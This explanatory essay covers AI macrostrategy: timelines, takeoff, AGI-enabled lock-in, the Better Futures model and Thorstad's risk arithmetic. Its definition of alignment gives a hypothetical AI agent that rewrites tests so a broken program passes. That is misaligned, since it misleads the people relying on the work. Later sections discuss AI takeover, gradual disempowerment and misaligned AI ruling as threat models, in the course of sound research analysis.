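# How advanced AI could shape humanity's long-run future, and how that is assessed

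## What a strategic assessment of advanced AI tries to answer

A strategic assessment of advanced AI is an attempt to work out how very capable AI systems could change humanity's prospects over the coming centuries, and which choices people can make now would make the most difference. Most of these choices are of familiar kinds, such as how much governments spend on safety research, whether they restrict chip exports, when companies release a model, and who gets access to it. The assessment is difficult because many uncertain steps lie between these decisions and the results that matter.

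The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general study of such questions *macrostrategy*. In an interview that Solman (2017) published as *How do we invest in the future of humanity?*, he described it as tracing the links between what people do today and outcomes that stretch indefinitely into the future. He acknowledged that economists struggle to predict the economy two years ahead, so predicting the effects of an action over a million years looks hopeless. His partial answer was to focus on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and ask how much one more person or million dollars would reduce the chance of it. If a few decisions about AI settle a great deal of what follows, it is enough to identify those decisions and the direction of their effects, without predicting the intervening centuries in detail.

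*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, describes a hypothetical case that shows why people might want to do this work early. Suppose a leading AI laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. Its managers would not know which abilities would come first, how hard the systems would be to build safely, or what rules for their use would turn out well for the world. An international agreement can easily take longer than 24 months to negotiate, so it would already be too late to make many of the useful choices.

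### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. A system that could replace people in most desk jobs, including bookkeepers, patent lawyers and software engineers, would qualify, but one that could only write excellent software would not. Usage varies a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that was mostly drafted by language models and checked by researchers, adopts a similar definition but lists several alternatives. Under one, a system must match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another, by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on it.

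*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Chess programs have outplayed every grandmaster for years, but only at chess. A superintelligence would also outperform the best people by a similar margin in biology, military planning and negotiation.

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a defined level of capability, though people often use the word for a single date. Dafoe quoted one from a survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent saw about a 10 per cent chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about a 25 per cent chance within two decades. *Takeoff* is the course and speed of capability growth from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If human-level AI arrived in 2030 and superintelligence in 2032, the takeoff would last two years.

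*Diffusion* is the spread of an existing capability through the economy, the state and daily life. It can be slow. Sarma and colleagues note that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Finally, *alignment* means that an AI system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. For example, suppose a company tells an AI agent to make a faulty program pass its tests. An aligned agent would fix the program, but a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that they pass while the program stays broken.

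### From a new capability to a lasting outcome

An assessment has to connect a capability, its deployment, the social change that follows, control over decisions, and an outcome that lasts. Sarma and colleagues separate the first three. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed when widely used products or work routines include it. Social change begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. Confusing these stages leads people to argue when they don't actually disagree. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

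The last two links extend the argument from economics to the long-run future, as illustrated by a danger on Dafoe's list that he calls robust totalitarianism. In this scenario, engineers develop reliable lie detection and autonomous weapons, and a government installs them along with sensors in every public place. Opposition becomes hard to organise, and power moves from the public to the leadership. If no one inside or outside the country can then remove that leadership, the result may be *lock-in*, where some feature of civilisation becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Any of these steps could fail, since the detectors might not work, courts might forbid them, or the regime might fall anyway. Any estimate of how likely lock-in is therefore has to include a judgement about every earlier step.

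The links do not always follow in order. A system that can find flaws in critical software is already dangerous when only its developer has it. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to base security measures on what systems can do, and labour and education policy on observed economic effects, which leave more time to adjust. They also warn against assuming that the delays seen with electricity will recur, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch and very capable systems might help speed their own adoption.

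A change to one link can reverse the best policy. Take two imaginary worlds in which AGI arrives in the same year. In one of them superintelligence follows after two years, and in the other after twenty. (*Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's account of takeoff, gives his labels: a takeoff of months or years is "moderate", one of decades or centuries "slow".)

If superintelligence arrives two years after AGI, a parliament might pass one major law before the systems it regulates are obsolete, and a ten-year alignment research programme that starts after AGI would finish eight years too late. Nearly everything useful would have to happen before AGI. Rival projects would also have little time to coordinate, so there is a case for drastic measures, such as putting the leading projects under a single authority with the power to halt them. If the gap is twenty years, that measure looks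 much worse, even though the danger of superintelligence and the values of the people choosing are the same. Governments could study how the systems behave, legislate after the first accidents and correct bad rules, while the single authority would hold extraordinary power for two decades with far less need for it.

*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an undated forum post, applies the same reasoning to research funding and advises against supporting even promising research that will probably take longer than the time available. The discussion beneath the post also shows how uncertain the crucial number can be. A first estimate put the transition from AI without dramatic effects to a world run by AI, or by whoever controls it, at a year or two, but a later correction gave a median of about 3.5 years and a 90 per cent interval from six months to fifteen years. That interval nearly covers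 both imaginary worlds, so a policy that suits only one of them is risky.

### Forecast, assessment and strategy

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, for instance that there is a 30 per cent chance of a takeoff shorter than three years. An *assessment* is a claim about how one thing depends on another, for instance that if takeoff is that short, safety research that begins after AGI will come too late. A *strategy* is a decision about what to do, such as funding that research now.

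A forecast is not enough to choose a strategy, though people often go straight from one to the other. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows there is a 20 per cent chance of some disaster still knows little about whether a particular action would make it less likely, which the assessment has to establish. Even then, two people who accept the same forecast and the same assessment may choose differently. A government official and a venture capitalist can weigh security against innovation in different ways, and the head of a laboratory may be able to act in weeks where a research funder needs a year. Better forecasting would not remove these differences, because they come from what people value and what they are able to do.

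*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* similarly distinguishes estimates of single quantities (timelines, takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment) from a model that combines them well enough to guide action. Several years ago, it guessed that hundreds of people worked on alignment and fewer than 20 worked mainly on combined models. The field has stayed small. *Macrostrategy research*, 80,000 Hours' guide for people considering this career, says that probably only dozens of people do dedicated research of this kind relevant to AI.

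### Considerations that reverse a plan

The combined model matters because one missing piece can reverse the answer. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at Oxford, defined a *crucial consideration* as one that "would overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach" about where to direct our efforts. He gives the example of a walker in a forest who is adjusting her course and working out how much water she can safely pour away. She then finds that the magnet in her compass has come loose, so her earlier calculations had no connection with where north was. A crucial consideration radically changes the expected value (the sum of the possible results, each weighted by its probability) of pursuing some large intermediate goal, such as faster progress in a technology.

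Several such points can follow one another and pull in opposite directions, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. His main technological example is public funding for nanotechnology. The funding seems worthwhile because nanotechnology could benefit medicine and clean energy. But it could also yield weapons of mass destruction, so perhaps governments should withhold the money. Then less responsible people would develop the technology first, so governments should fund it after all. But if the responsible side is already ahead, more money only shortens the time for preparation. Yet serious preparation starts only once a serious project exists, and a project that starts early will run for longer, which favours starting at once. However, superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology could not remove those of superintelligence. It would therefore be better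 for superintelligence to come first, which is a reason to oppose the funding. Finally, open opposition would alienate the scientists whose help one needs. The advice has changed direction six times, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that the ladder ended there.

He offered several explanations for why this happens so often with the long-run future and so rarely in private life. Billions of people have tried to live well and have learned from the results, but nobody has steered a civilisation through the arrival of superintelligence. Humanity may also be close enough to a turning point to see roughly what it involves, but too far away to know what would help. He gave the example of a secretary in a computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. If the list's main long-run effect is to speed up AI research slightly, and faster AI research is bad,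 it may have made the world worse.

One could take that as a reason to give up on the whole exercise, and the objection has some force, because a method without a stopping point lets people justify almost anything by stopping at a convenient conclusion. The usual remedy is to check conclusions against results, but 80,000 Hours concedes that this is mostly not possible here. Bostrom recommended avoiding hasty action, especially action that cannot be undone. He also recommended changing one's estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to demand, because another such argument will probably turn up, and building society's capacity to think about such questions. This advice is sensible, though waiting is sometimes irreversible too. Finding such considerations became the stated task of the Macrostrategy Research Group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Dafoe worked.

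### How the question developed

The history of the subject includes at least one reversal of this kind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the early ideas to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good then described how machines could advance so far. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now means a takeoff in which AI's own contribution to AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine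 early. Elsewhere in his argument, he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made that condition the central problem. If one project could pull so far ahead that it could impose its goals on the world, humanity's future would depend on those goals. In his talk that year, Bostrom said he would prefer AI to arrive a little more slowly than it was likely to, and computer hardware to improve more slowly too, to leave time for work on control. The same concern for human survival had led Good, half a century earlier, to want the machine built early.

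Dafoe added politics to the assessment. In his terms, AI safety deals with how people build AI, and AI governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it. His agenda covers what is technically possible, how firms and states are likely to behave, and what arrangements people would ideally want. The dangers it lists include totalitarianism, misaligned superhuman systems, war between great powers, and a slower process in which competition repeatedly forces everyone to give up some of what they value to keep their wealth and power.

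*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a range of "grand challenges", developments that would force weighty and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. They include a seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons, the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space. Much of the thinking about superintelligence had treated alignment as the single hurdle, assuming that humanity would permanently lose control if it failed and that AI would solve the remaining problems if it succeeded. The paper rejects this view. Aligned AI could help with many of the challenges, but some would arrive before it did, and some remedies, such as an agreement to share power after AGI, are feasible only in advance.

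The argument depends heavily on how much AI speeds up technology. If the century after 1925 were compressed into ten years, the first atomic bomb would fall three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide on his reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a quite different and much riskier course. If AI speeds up technology by much less than tenfold, institutions will have more time and the case for preparing on every front at once will be weaker, although the problems will be the same.

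The wider list also complicates older advice. In 2014 Bostrom's best guess was that the leading AI project should be many years ahead of the next, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, so that no one can seize power with it. A long lead gives a project time for safety work but also concentrates power. Anyone who recommends one needs to estimate both effects, and in 2014 most of the attention went to the time for safety work.

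There is a reasonable case for leaving the newer problems until later, since some of the older dangers are already showing early signs and future AI tools may make the speculative questions easier to answer. 80,000 Hours reply that nobody knows which risks will prove urgent, and that AI progress is too uneven to count on AI's help with this kind of research soon. Their reply is strong for some problems, such as getting rivals to share power, because rivals have more reason to agree before any of them pulls ahead, while the winner is still unknown. Work on problems where mistakes can be corrected later can more reasonably wait.

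## Which long-run outcomes are at stake, and what could make them last

Whether people can later correct a mistake about AI depends on the situation it leaves them in. A parliament can repeal a badly designed tax on data centres, but extinction is permanent. Many of the outcomes that writers on AI worry about fall between these extremes, and it is much harder to judge how permanent they would be.

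Human extinction needs the least explanation. No people are left, although AI systems might carry on without them.

People could also survive but lose their influence. This might follow an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. It might also happen without a sudden seizure of power, through *gradual disempowerment*, in which institutions come to depend less on human work and consent until people's wishes stop mattering. People might still be healthy and well fed, but they would be unable to change a policy that harmed them.

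One outcome at stake is permanent rule by a small group of humans. If a junta's army and police were loyal AI systems, it would not need soldiers who might refuse an order, so the usual ways of removing a junta would no longer work.

A future could be stable but mediocre without a tyrant. A hurried treaty signed soon after AGI arrives could, for example, give almost everything beyond Earth to owners who leave it idle, with no way for anyone to amend the treaty afterwards. Everyone on Earth would be rich and safe, but humanity would never do most of what it could have done.

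A flourishing future comes close to the best people could have achieved. In most accounts, disease and poverty would be rare or gone, but the accounts differ widely on what else it would contain.

These categories overlap. Permanently losing most of humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe, so the world of the idle treaty might be one, even though nobody in it is poor or afraid. Many people would find that an odd use of "catastrophe", and someone who hears that a policy reduces existential risk will probably picture fewer deaths.

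### Lasting effects without AGI

AI could push the world towards any of these outcomes well before it can do most people's work. It could do so through at least five channels: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, the distribution of power, how societies form beliefs, and the values that steer the future.

Many of AI's effects on science would be large but temporary. If Thomas Edison had never worked on the light bulb, someone else would probably have invented it soon afterwards. If AI finds a drug ten years early, patients benefit for those ten years, and then medicine is roughly where it would have been anyway. The effects last longer when an earlier discovery prevents something irreversible, for instance if a vaccine arrives just before an engineered pandemic instead of just after it. AI could also make such a pandemic more likely. AlphaFold 2, a narrow tool that predicts the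 shapes of proteins, made rapid progress on a problem that had held biologists up for years. An equally narrow tool could help someone design a pathogen, and such fast progress would leave regulators less time to respond.

Narrow AI systems could also change the chance of a major war. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI makes hidden launchers easy to find, a government that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to fire early. Other applications could reduce the chance of war. For example, automated monitoring of dangerous laboratories could let rival states check that they are each keeping their promises, which might lead them to sign agreements they would reject today.

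Ordinary commerce could shift the distribution of power. A company with more data and computing power builds better products, wins more customers and so collects more data. If machines eventually do most of the work, income will go mainly to the people who own them. Governments use AI too, and China has already used facial recognition to watch its Uighur population.

AI also affects what people believe, through recommendation systems and programs that tailor arguments to each reader. If every faction uses such programs, people may stop trusting any source that their opponents also trust. This loss of shared trust seems less likely than the other effects to become permanent on its own. The main danger is that a society that cannot agree on whether a pandemic is under way will also struggle to solve its other problems.

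The least obvious way AI could shape the long-run future is by changing which values survive. Competition has often decided this. Japan largely gave up firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns and kept its samurai-dominated order for more than two centuries, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI could reduce this kind of pressure by making agreements easier to enforce, or it could increase the pressure. Human workers need some rest and contentment to keep going, which limits how hard competition can push them. Digital people, meaning conscious computer simulations of people, might edit their own preferences to become more productive, which would remove this limit.

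The evidence for these channels is uneven. Facial recognition clearly helps a regime identify its opponents today, but it is less clear whether it would keep the regime in power for a thousand years. Arguments that a regime could last that long mostly depend on AGI.

### Survival and flourishing

Much of the work on the long-run future has focused on preventing extinction and AI takeover. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that making good futures better could be an equally urgent priority, or even the main one. He reasons that a future that avoids these disasters could still fall far short of what is possible.

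MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, approximates the expected value of the future as S × F. *Surviving* (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if it does. If the best feasible future counts as 1 and a worthless one as 0, the product is the share of the achievable value that we should expect.

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) uses illustrative figures of 80 per cent for survival and 10 per cent for flourishing, which multiply to 0.08. With the other figure held fixed, raising survival to 90 per cent gives 0.09, while raising flourishing to 20 per cent gives 0.16. Raising survival to 100 per cent gives only 0.10, whereas raising flourishing to 100 per cent gives 0.80.

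This shows how much there is to gain from each factor, but not how hard those gains are to achieve. With these numbers, one percentage point of flourishing is worth eight percentage points of survival. But if a foundation could buy either one point of survival or a tenth of a point of flourishing for the same money, survival would be the better purchase, with a gain of 0.0010 compared with 0.0008. MacAskill also thinks that flourishing is the more neglected of the two, which would tend to make progress on it cheaper. However, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of a later paper in the series, acknowledges that the work is exploratory and that it is still unclear how tractable the problem is.

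An average of 10 per cent is also consistent with quite different prospects. Nearly every surviving civilisation might achieve about a tenth of what it could, or one in ten might achieve almost everything and the rest almost nothing. In the second case, it would be best to find out what separates the successful civilisations from the others and work on that.

The two factors may not move independently either. Suppose that a long lead for one AI project raises survival from 80 to 90 per cent, but the resulting concentration of power lowers flourishing from 10 to 8 per cent. The product then falls from 0.080 to 0.072, even though someone who looked only at survival would recommend the lead.

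### Objections to the Better Futures argument

The argument is much weaker if good futures are easy to reach. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which argues that they are not, compares trying to reach one to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition might succeed because the island is big, meaning that a wide range of societies would be close to the best possible without anyone aiming for a precise ideal. Or the island might be small but the navigation good, meaning that people converge on the correct moral view and act on it, or that those who hold it get most of what they want by bargaining with everyone else.

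How many possible futures count as close to the best depends on how value grows with resources. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. If doubling the resources, used well, can double the value, a contented civilisation that never leaves Earth misses nearly all the value it could have achieved. Another view is that a few billion good lives are already close to the best there can be, so the same civilisation would have little left to gain. Both views have defenders, and people who hold the second have good reason to put survival first.

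Bargaining could help even if the first view is right. People who care about their homes, families and traditions might keep Earth, while people who want to fill the galaxy with happy minds take the rest of it. Each group would get most of what it wants. Bargaining works badly when one group thinks the other's use of its share is monstrous, and it does not work at all if a few people hold all the power and see no need to bargain.

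A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to measure "achievable value". The figure of 10 per cent presupposes a zero, a maximum and a way to place futures between them, all of which depend on a moral theory. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories, one of which scores a likely future at 0.9 and the other at 0.01. The average is about 0.46, which neither theory supports, and averaging assumes that the two theories use the same units. The model can still help people reason about which factor is further from its maximum, but it would be unwise to compare actual projects by their numerical scores.

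A scale from 0 to 1 also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one with vast numbers of suffering digital minds. If nine in ten futures in which humanity survives are worth 0.2 and the tenth is worth −1, flourishing averages 0.08. Replacing the terrible future with one worth 0 raises the average to 0.18 without improving any of the good futures. If the average were below zero, a higher chance of survival would make the expected outcome worse.

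*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series, finds the central argument surprisingly robust but often too speculative about how the future will go. That seems fair. Any claim to improve the distant future has to explain why the improvement would last, so the most important thing missing is a mechanism that would make it permanent.

### How AGI could make a society permanent

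Governments have rarely succeeded in building institutions that last. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich, for example, lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove most of the reasons for such failures. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. This is stricter than being able to do most economically valuable work, but it doesn't require superintelligence. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such systems and gave it the means to defend itself, they think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They say much less about how likely anyone is to do this than about whether it is feasible.

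Definitions of lock-in vary, and *What is lock-in?* collects several. In one that Riedel used earlier, values lock in when a single AGI at the head of the world order holds values that do not change. In the joint paper, a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. This avoids having to say who is unable to change the feature, which is awkward when the AI systems protecting it do not want change. A drawback, which the three acknowledge, is that the definition treats a dictator's rash decree the same way as the settled view of a society that has deliberated for centuries and remains open to persuasion.

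An institution with AGI could preserve its founders' goals by storing an entire mind that understood them and questioning it whenever a new case came up. By contrast, written constitutions record rather little of what their founders thought, and nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about later questions such as gene editing.

Keeping several copies would protect that mind from damage. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between checks, and that the errors are independent. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies it is about 0.001 per cent, and it keeps falling exponentially as copies are added. Engineers can protect a computation in the same way, by running each step on several machines and taking the most common answer. An earthquake would damage every copy in one building, so the institution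 would spread them around the world. This part of the argument is strong because the mathematics is well understood and the argument assumes only that AGI runs on digital hardware, as almost all AI does today.

Storing an AI system's goals perfectly does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay constant. Any AI system that governs has to keep learning, and new information might shift its goals even if it processes every bit correctly. Suppose its goal is to make decisions democratically, and thousands of years later the citizens include digital people. If one of them makes a million copies of herself just before an election, the AI has to decide whether she gets a million extra votes, because the founders never said.

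*AGI and Lock-in* suggests restarting the original mind, with no memory of the intervening years, and explaining the case to it. Many copies could hear the facts in different orders and then compare their verdicts. Less experienced copies could supervise those that have spent longer in the world. These methods should work well against random drift but less well against a flaw that every copy shares, because the copies can all make the same mistake, and majority votes help only when errors are independent.

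If an argument keeps destabilising the system, the institution could keep its AI away from that argument or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy and technological development altogether. That might preserve the goal, but a society that stops developing technology too early will be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun kills most life on it, in one to two billion years. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about preventing drift than about storage, and they say they cannot rule out every source of it.

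The argument also depends on someone solving alignment. Once dominant, the institution would have an easier task than a company in a race, because human-level systems would be enough and it could forbid rival systems while using slow and expensive methods to check its own. If alignment fails before then, according to the paper, misaligned AI systems would likely end up ruling, so ordinary human politics would probably not return.

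Past regimes fell to invasion, rebellion, disputed successions and new technologies that favoured other values. A world institution that enforced its values everywhere would have no foreign enemies unless it met aliens. AI soldiers that shared its goals would not mutiny, and AI rulers would not age. The absence of ageing may matter less than it seems, because the paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

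As an extreme measure, the institution could assign an AI observer to every human being. In 2022, hardware with about the computing power of a human brain rented for roughly $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, or some seven times world output. A hundredfold fall in the price would reduce the total to around 7 per cent of world output. By the paper's figures, the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so at those rates a hundredfold fall would take roughly one to three decades. The institution could probably manage with much less surveillance, such as watching only for weapons of mass destruction, rival armies and unauthorised departures into space.

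The case for enforcement is convincing only once the institution has overwhelming power. The paper assumes this power without explaining how anyone would gain it, which depends on the rivalry between states and developers. After that point, the main risk the paper identifies is cybersecurity, because a hack that would damage one country among two hundred might bring down a world government.

*AGI and Lock-in* was partly a response to a gap that supporters had already noticed. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky had called his own discussion of billion-year societies "pretty hand-wavy" and listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument about this century's importance. *AGI and Lock-in* explains much of how such a society could be engineered, but leaves open whether people would want one. Some rulers certainly would, and a group might,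 for decent reasons, permanently forbid a weapon that could end civilisation. But most people may not want to create something they couldn't undo if they changed their minds.

A government may also entrench itself for a million years without any single step looking like a decision to do so. It could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for a few centuries, and so on.

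### The arithmetic of persistence

A simple formula shows how secure such an arrangement has to be. If the chance of reversal per year is λ and does not change, the probability that the arrangement still stands after T years is

P(T) = exp(−λT).

With a 1 per cent chance of reversal each year (λ = 0.01), the half-life is ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 years. The chance of lasting a century is 37 per cent, and of lasting a thousand years about 1 in 22,000. For at least an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk of reversal has to be below about 1 in 1.4 million. A regime can therefore seem permanent to everyone living under it and still have no influence on the distant future.

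Nobody knows λ, the yearly risk, for an AGI-based institution, and putting an average guess into the formula would be a mistake. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that the yearly risk is 1 per cent and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is one in ten million. The average risk is about 0.9 per cent, which would make survival for 10,000 years practically impossible. But the correct probability of surviving that long is almost 10 per cent, because the institution almost certainly survives if the risk really is one in ten million. Nearly all of the chance of very long survival comes from the possibility that reversal is extremely unlikely. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore matters even to someone who doubts it, unless they are nearly certain it is wrong.

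The risk could also fall over time. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every century. Then λT is 1 for the first century, a half for the second and a quarter for the third, and the total never exceeds 2. The chance of lasting indefinitely is exp(−2), or about 14 per cent. A regime that keeps strengthening itself could therefore last indefinitely even if it isn't secure at the start.

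### Thorstad's objection

The same arithmetic applies to humanity's own survival. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that believing existential risk is high tends to undermine the belief that reducing it is astronomically valuable, though many people hold both beliefs.

The simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, which comes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value v. In every century, including this one, there is the same risk r of extinction, after which no more value accrues. The expected value of the future is

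v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, this comes to 4v. Suppose that someone removes all of this century's risk but leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, which is worth v, and afterwards faces the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total is 5v, so the gain is only v, the value of one century.

This result does not depend on the level of risk. If r is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999v, and removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000v, again a gain of v. When risk is higher, removing this century's share is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it protects is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv, so halving it from 20 to 10 per cent is worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent.

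Even one century contains billions of lives, and a cheap way to prevent a catastrophe could be worth funding for the sake of people alive today. Thorstad accepts this but objects to the claim that such work is worth incomparably more than, say, reducing poverty.

Two obvious changes to the model add little to the value of reducing risk when r, the risk per century, is high. The first is to assume that later centuries may be better than this one. Suppose value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first. If v is the value of the first century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v when r is 20 per cent and 49,950v when r is 0.2 per cent, so this change matters far more if risk is low. The second is to assume that an action cuts the risk by a tenth in every century for ever. If every century has the same value and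 r is 20 per cent, even that is worth only five-ninths of v.

The objection applies to flourishing as well as survival, though the paper leaves this for future work. If r stays at 20 per cent, civilisation has a half-life of about three centuries. Permanently doubling the value of each century would then add 4v, which is four times as much as removing this century's risk altogether, but far less than it would add if civilisation lasted millions of years. The same level of risk would also keep any human tyranny from lasting very long.

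### Whether the danger could pass

Defenders of the astronomical claim can reply that the risk will not stay constant. Perhaps humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a *time of perils*, when it has technology powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to manage the danger. If humanity survives this period, the risk falls and stays low. Suppose the period lasts only this century and the risk afterwards is 0.1 per cent per century. Removing this century's 20 per cent risk then raises the value of the future from 800v to 1,000v, a gain of 200v, compared with v if the risk stayed constant.

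The reply needs the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be very low. *High risk, low reward* calculates what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, if the danger lasts for N centuries:

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
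| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

A person who faces a 20 per cent chance of death on each day of one weekend, and probably a long life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same daily danger lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does on Saturday, so she might do better to enjoy the day than to spend it trying to stay safe. Humanity is in a similar position if its danger lasts for fifty centuries. Even a very safe future afterwards adds almost nothing to the value of reducing risk now, because humanity is so unlikely to reach it.

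Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why risk would fall by a factor of a hundred or more within a few centuries, even though technology will presumably keep getting more powerful. *High risk, low reward* examines three explanations and finds them unconvincing.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would have only twenty times as many people to protect. For India or China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the factor would be less than seven. This would give countries a stronger motive, but one still orders of magnitude weaker than the reply requires.

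Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model suggests that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose. But risk in his model comes from consumption, whereas the main worries are about technology. Some safety technologies are also dangerous themselves. For example, a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. He also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, which it has not done so far.

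Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined, compared with 1 in 6 from all sources. A colony on Mars would probably do little to stop a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

The paper sets aside a fourth explanation, that AI itself could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions to settle in one article. This explanation is the most relevant here, and *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the argument for it. An institution that could enforce a worldwide ban on weapons of mass destruction for millions of years might keep the risk of extinction very low. It would have to be established soon, because each further century at 20 per cent risk cuts the chance of surviving until then by a fifth. It would also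 have to be extremely reliable. If its failure meant extinction, keeping the risk to 0.1 per cent per century would require the institution to have a half-life of about 69,000 years, several times longer than cities have existed.

But an institution able to enforce such a ban could enforce almost anything else. The power that makes extinction unlikely could also make rule by a few people permanent, or preserve mediocre arrangements that people would later have wanted to improve. Someone who relies on AI to end the time of perils therefore has to assume both that the protection will last and that the arrangements preserved with it will be good.

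Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, suggests keeping options open where people don't yet know enough to decide. New laws on space resources or the rights of AI systems could expire unless legislators renew them, much as Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international satellite project, is a modern precedent. It began under interim agreements, which helped to bring in countries other than the United States, and definitive agreements came into force nine years later. MacAskill warns that he has not vetted his proposals deeply and that some may do harm.

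Expiry dates work well for rules whose lapse would only be inconvenient, but much less well for a ban on civilisation-ending weapons. Under Jefferson's rule, the ban would come up for renewal about five times a century. If a single failure to renew it led to extinction, each vote would need a 99.98 per cent chance of passing to keep the risk near 0.1 per cent per century. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an intermediate design in which an institution resists every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as change by democratic vote. That would let people correct the founders' mistakes, but it would also let them vote to remove the protection.

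## When advanced AI might arrive

Weapons bans, expiry clauses and safety research all take years to prepare, so their value depends partly on how long people have before AGI arrives. Forecasters estimate the date mainly by surveying AI researchers, collecting forecasts from panels and online platforms, calculating how much computing power AGI would need, or extending measured trends in what AI systems can do. Their estimates range from 2028 to the end of the century, and much of that range comes from people answering different questions.

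### Asking researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed published machine-learning researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gathered answers from 2,778 researchers about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. *Full automation of labour* arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both require more than AGI, which only has to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

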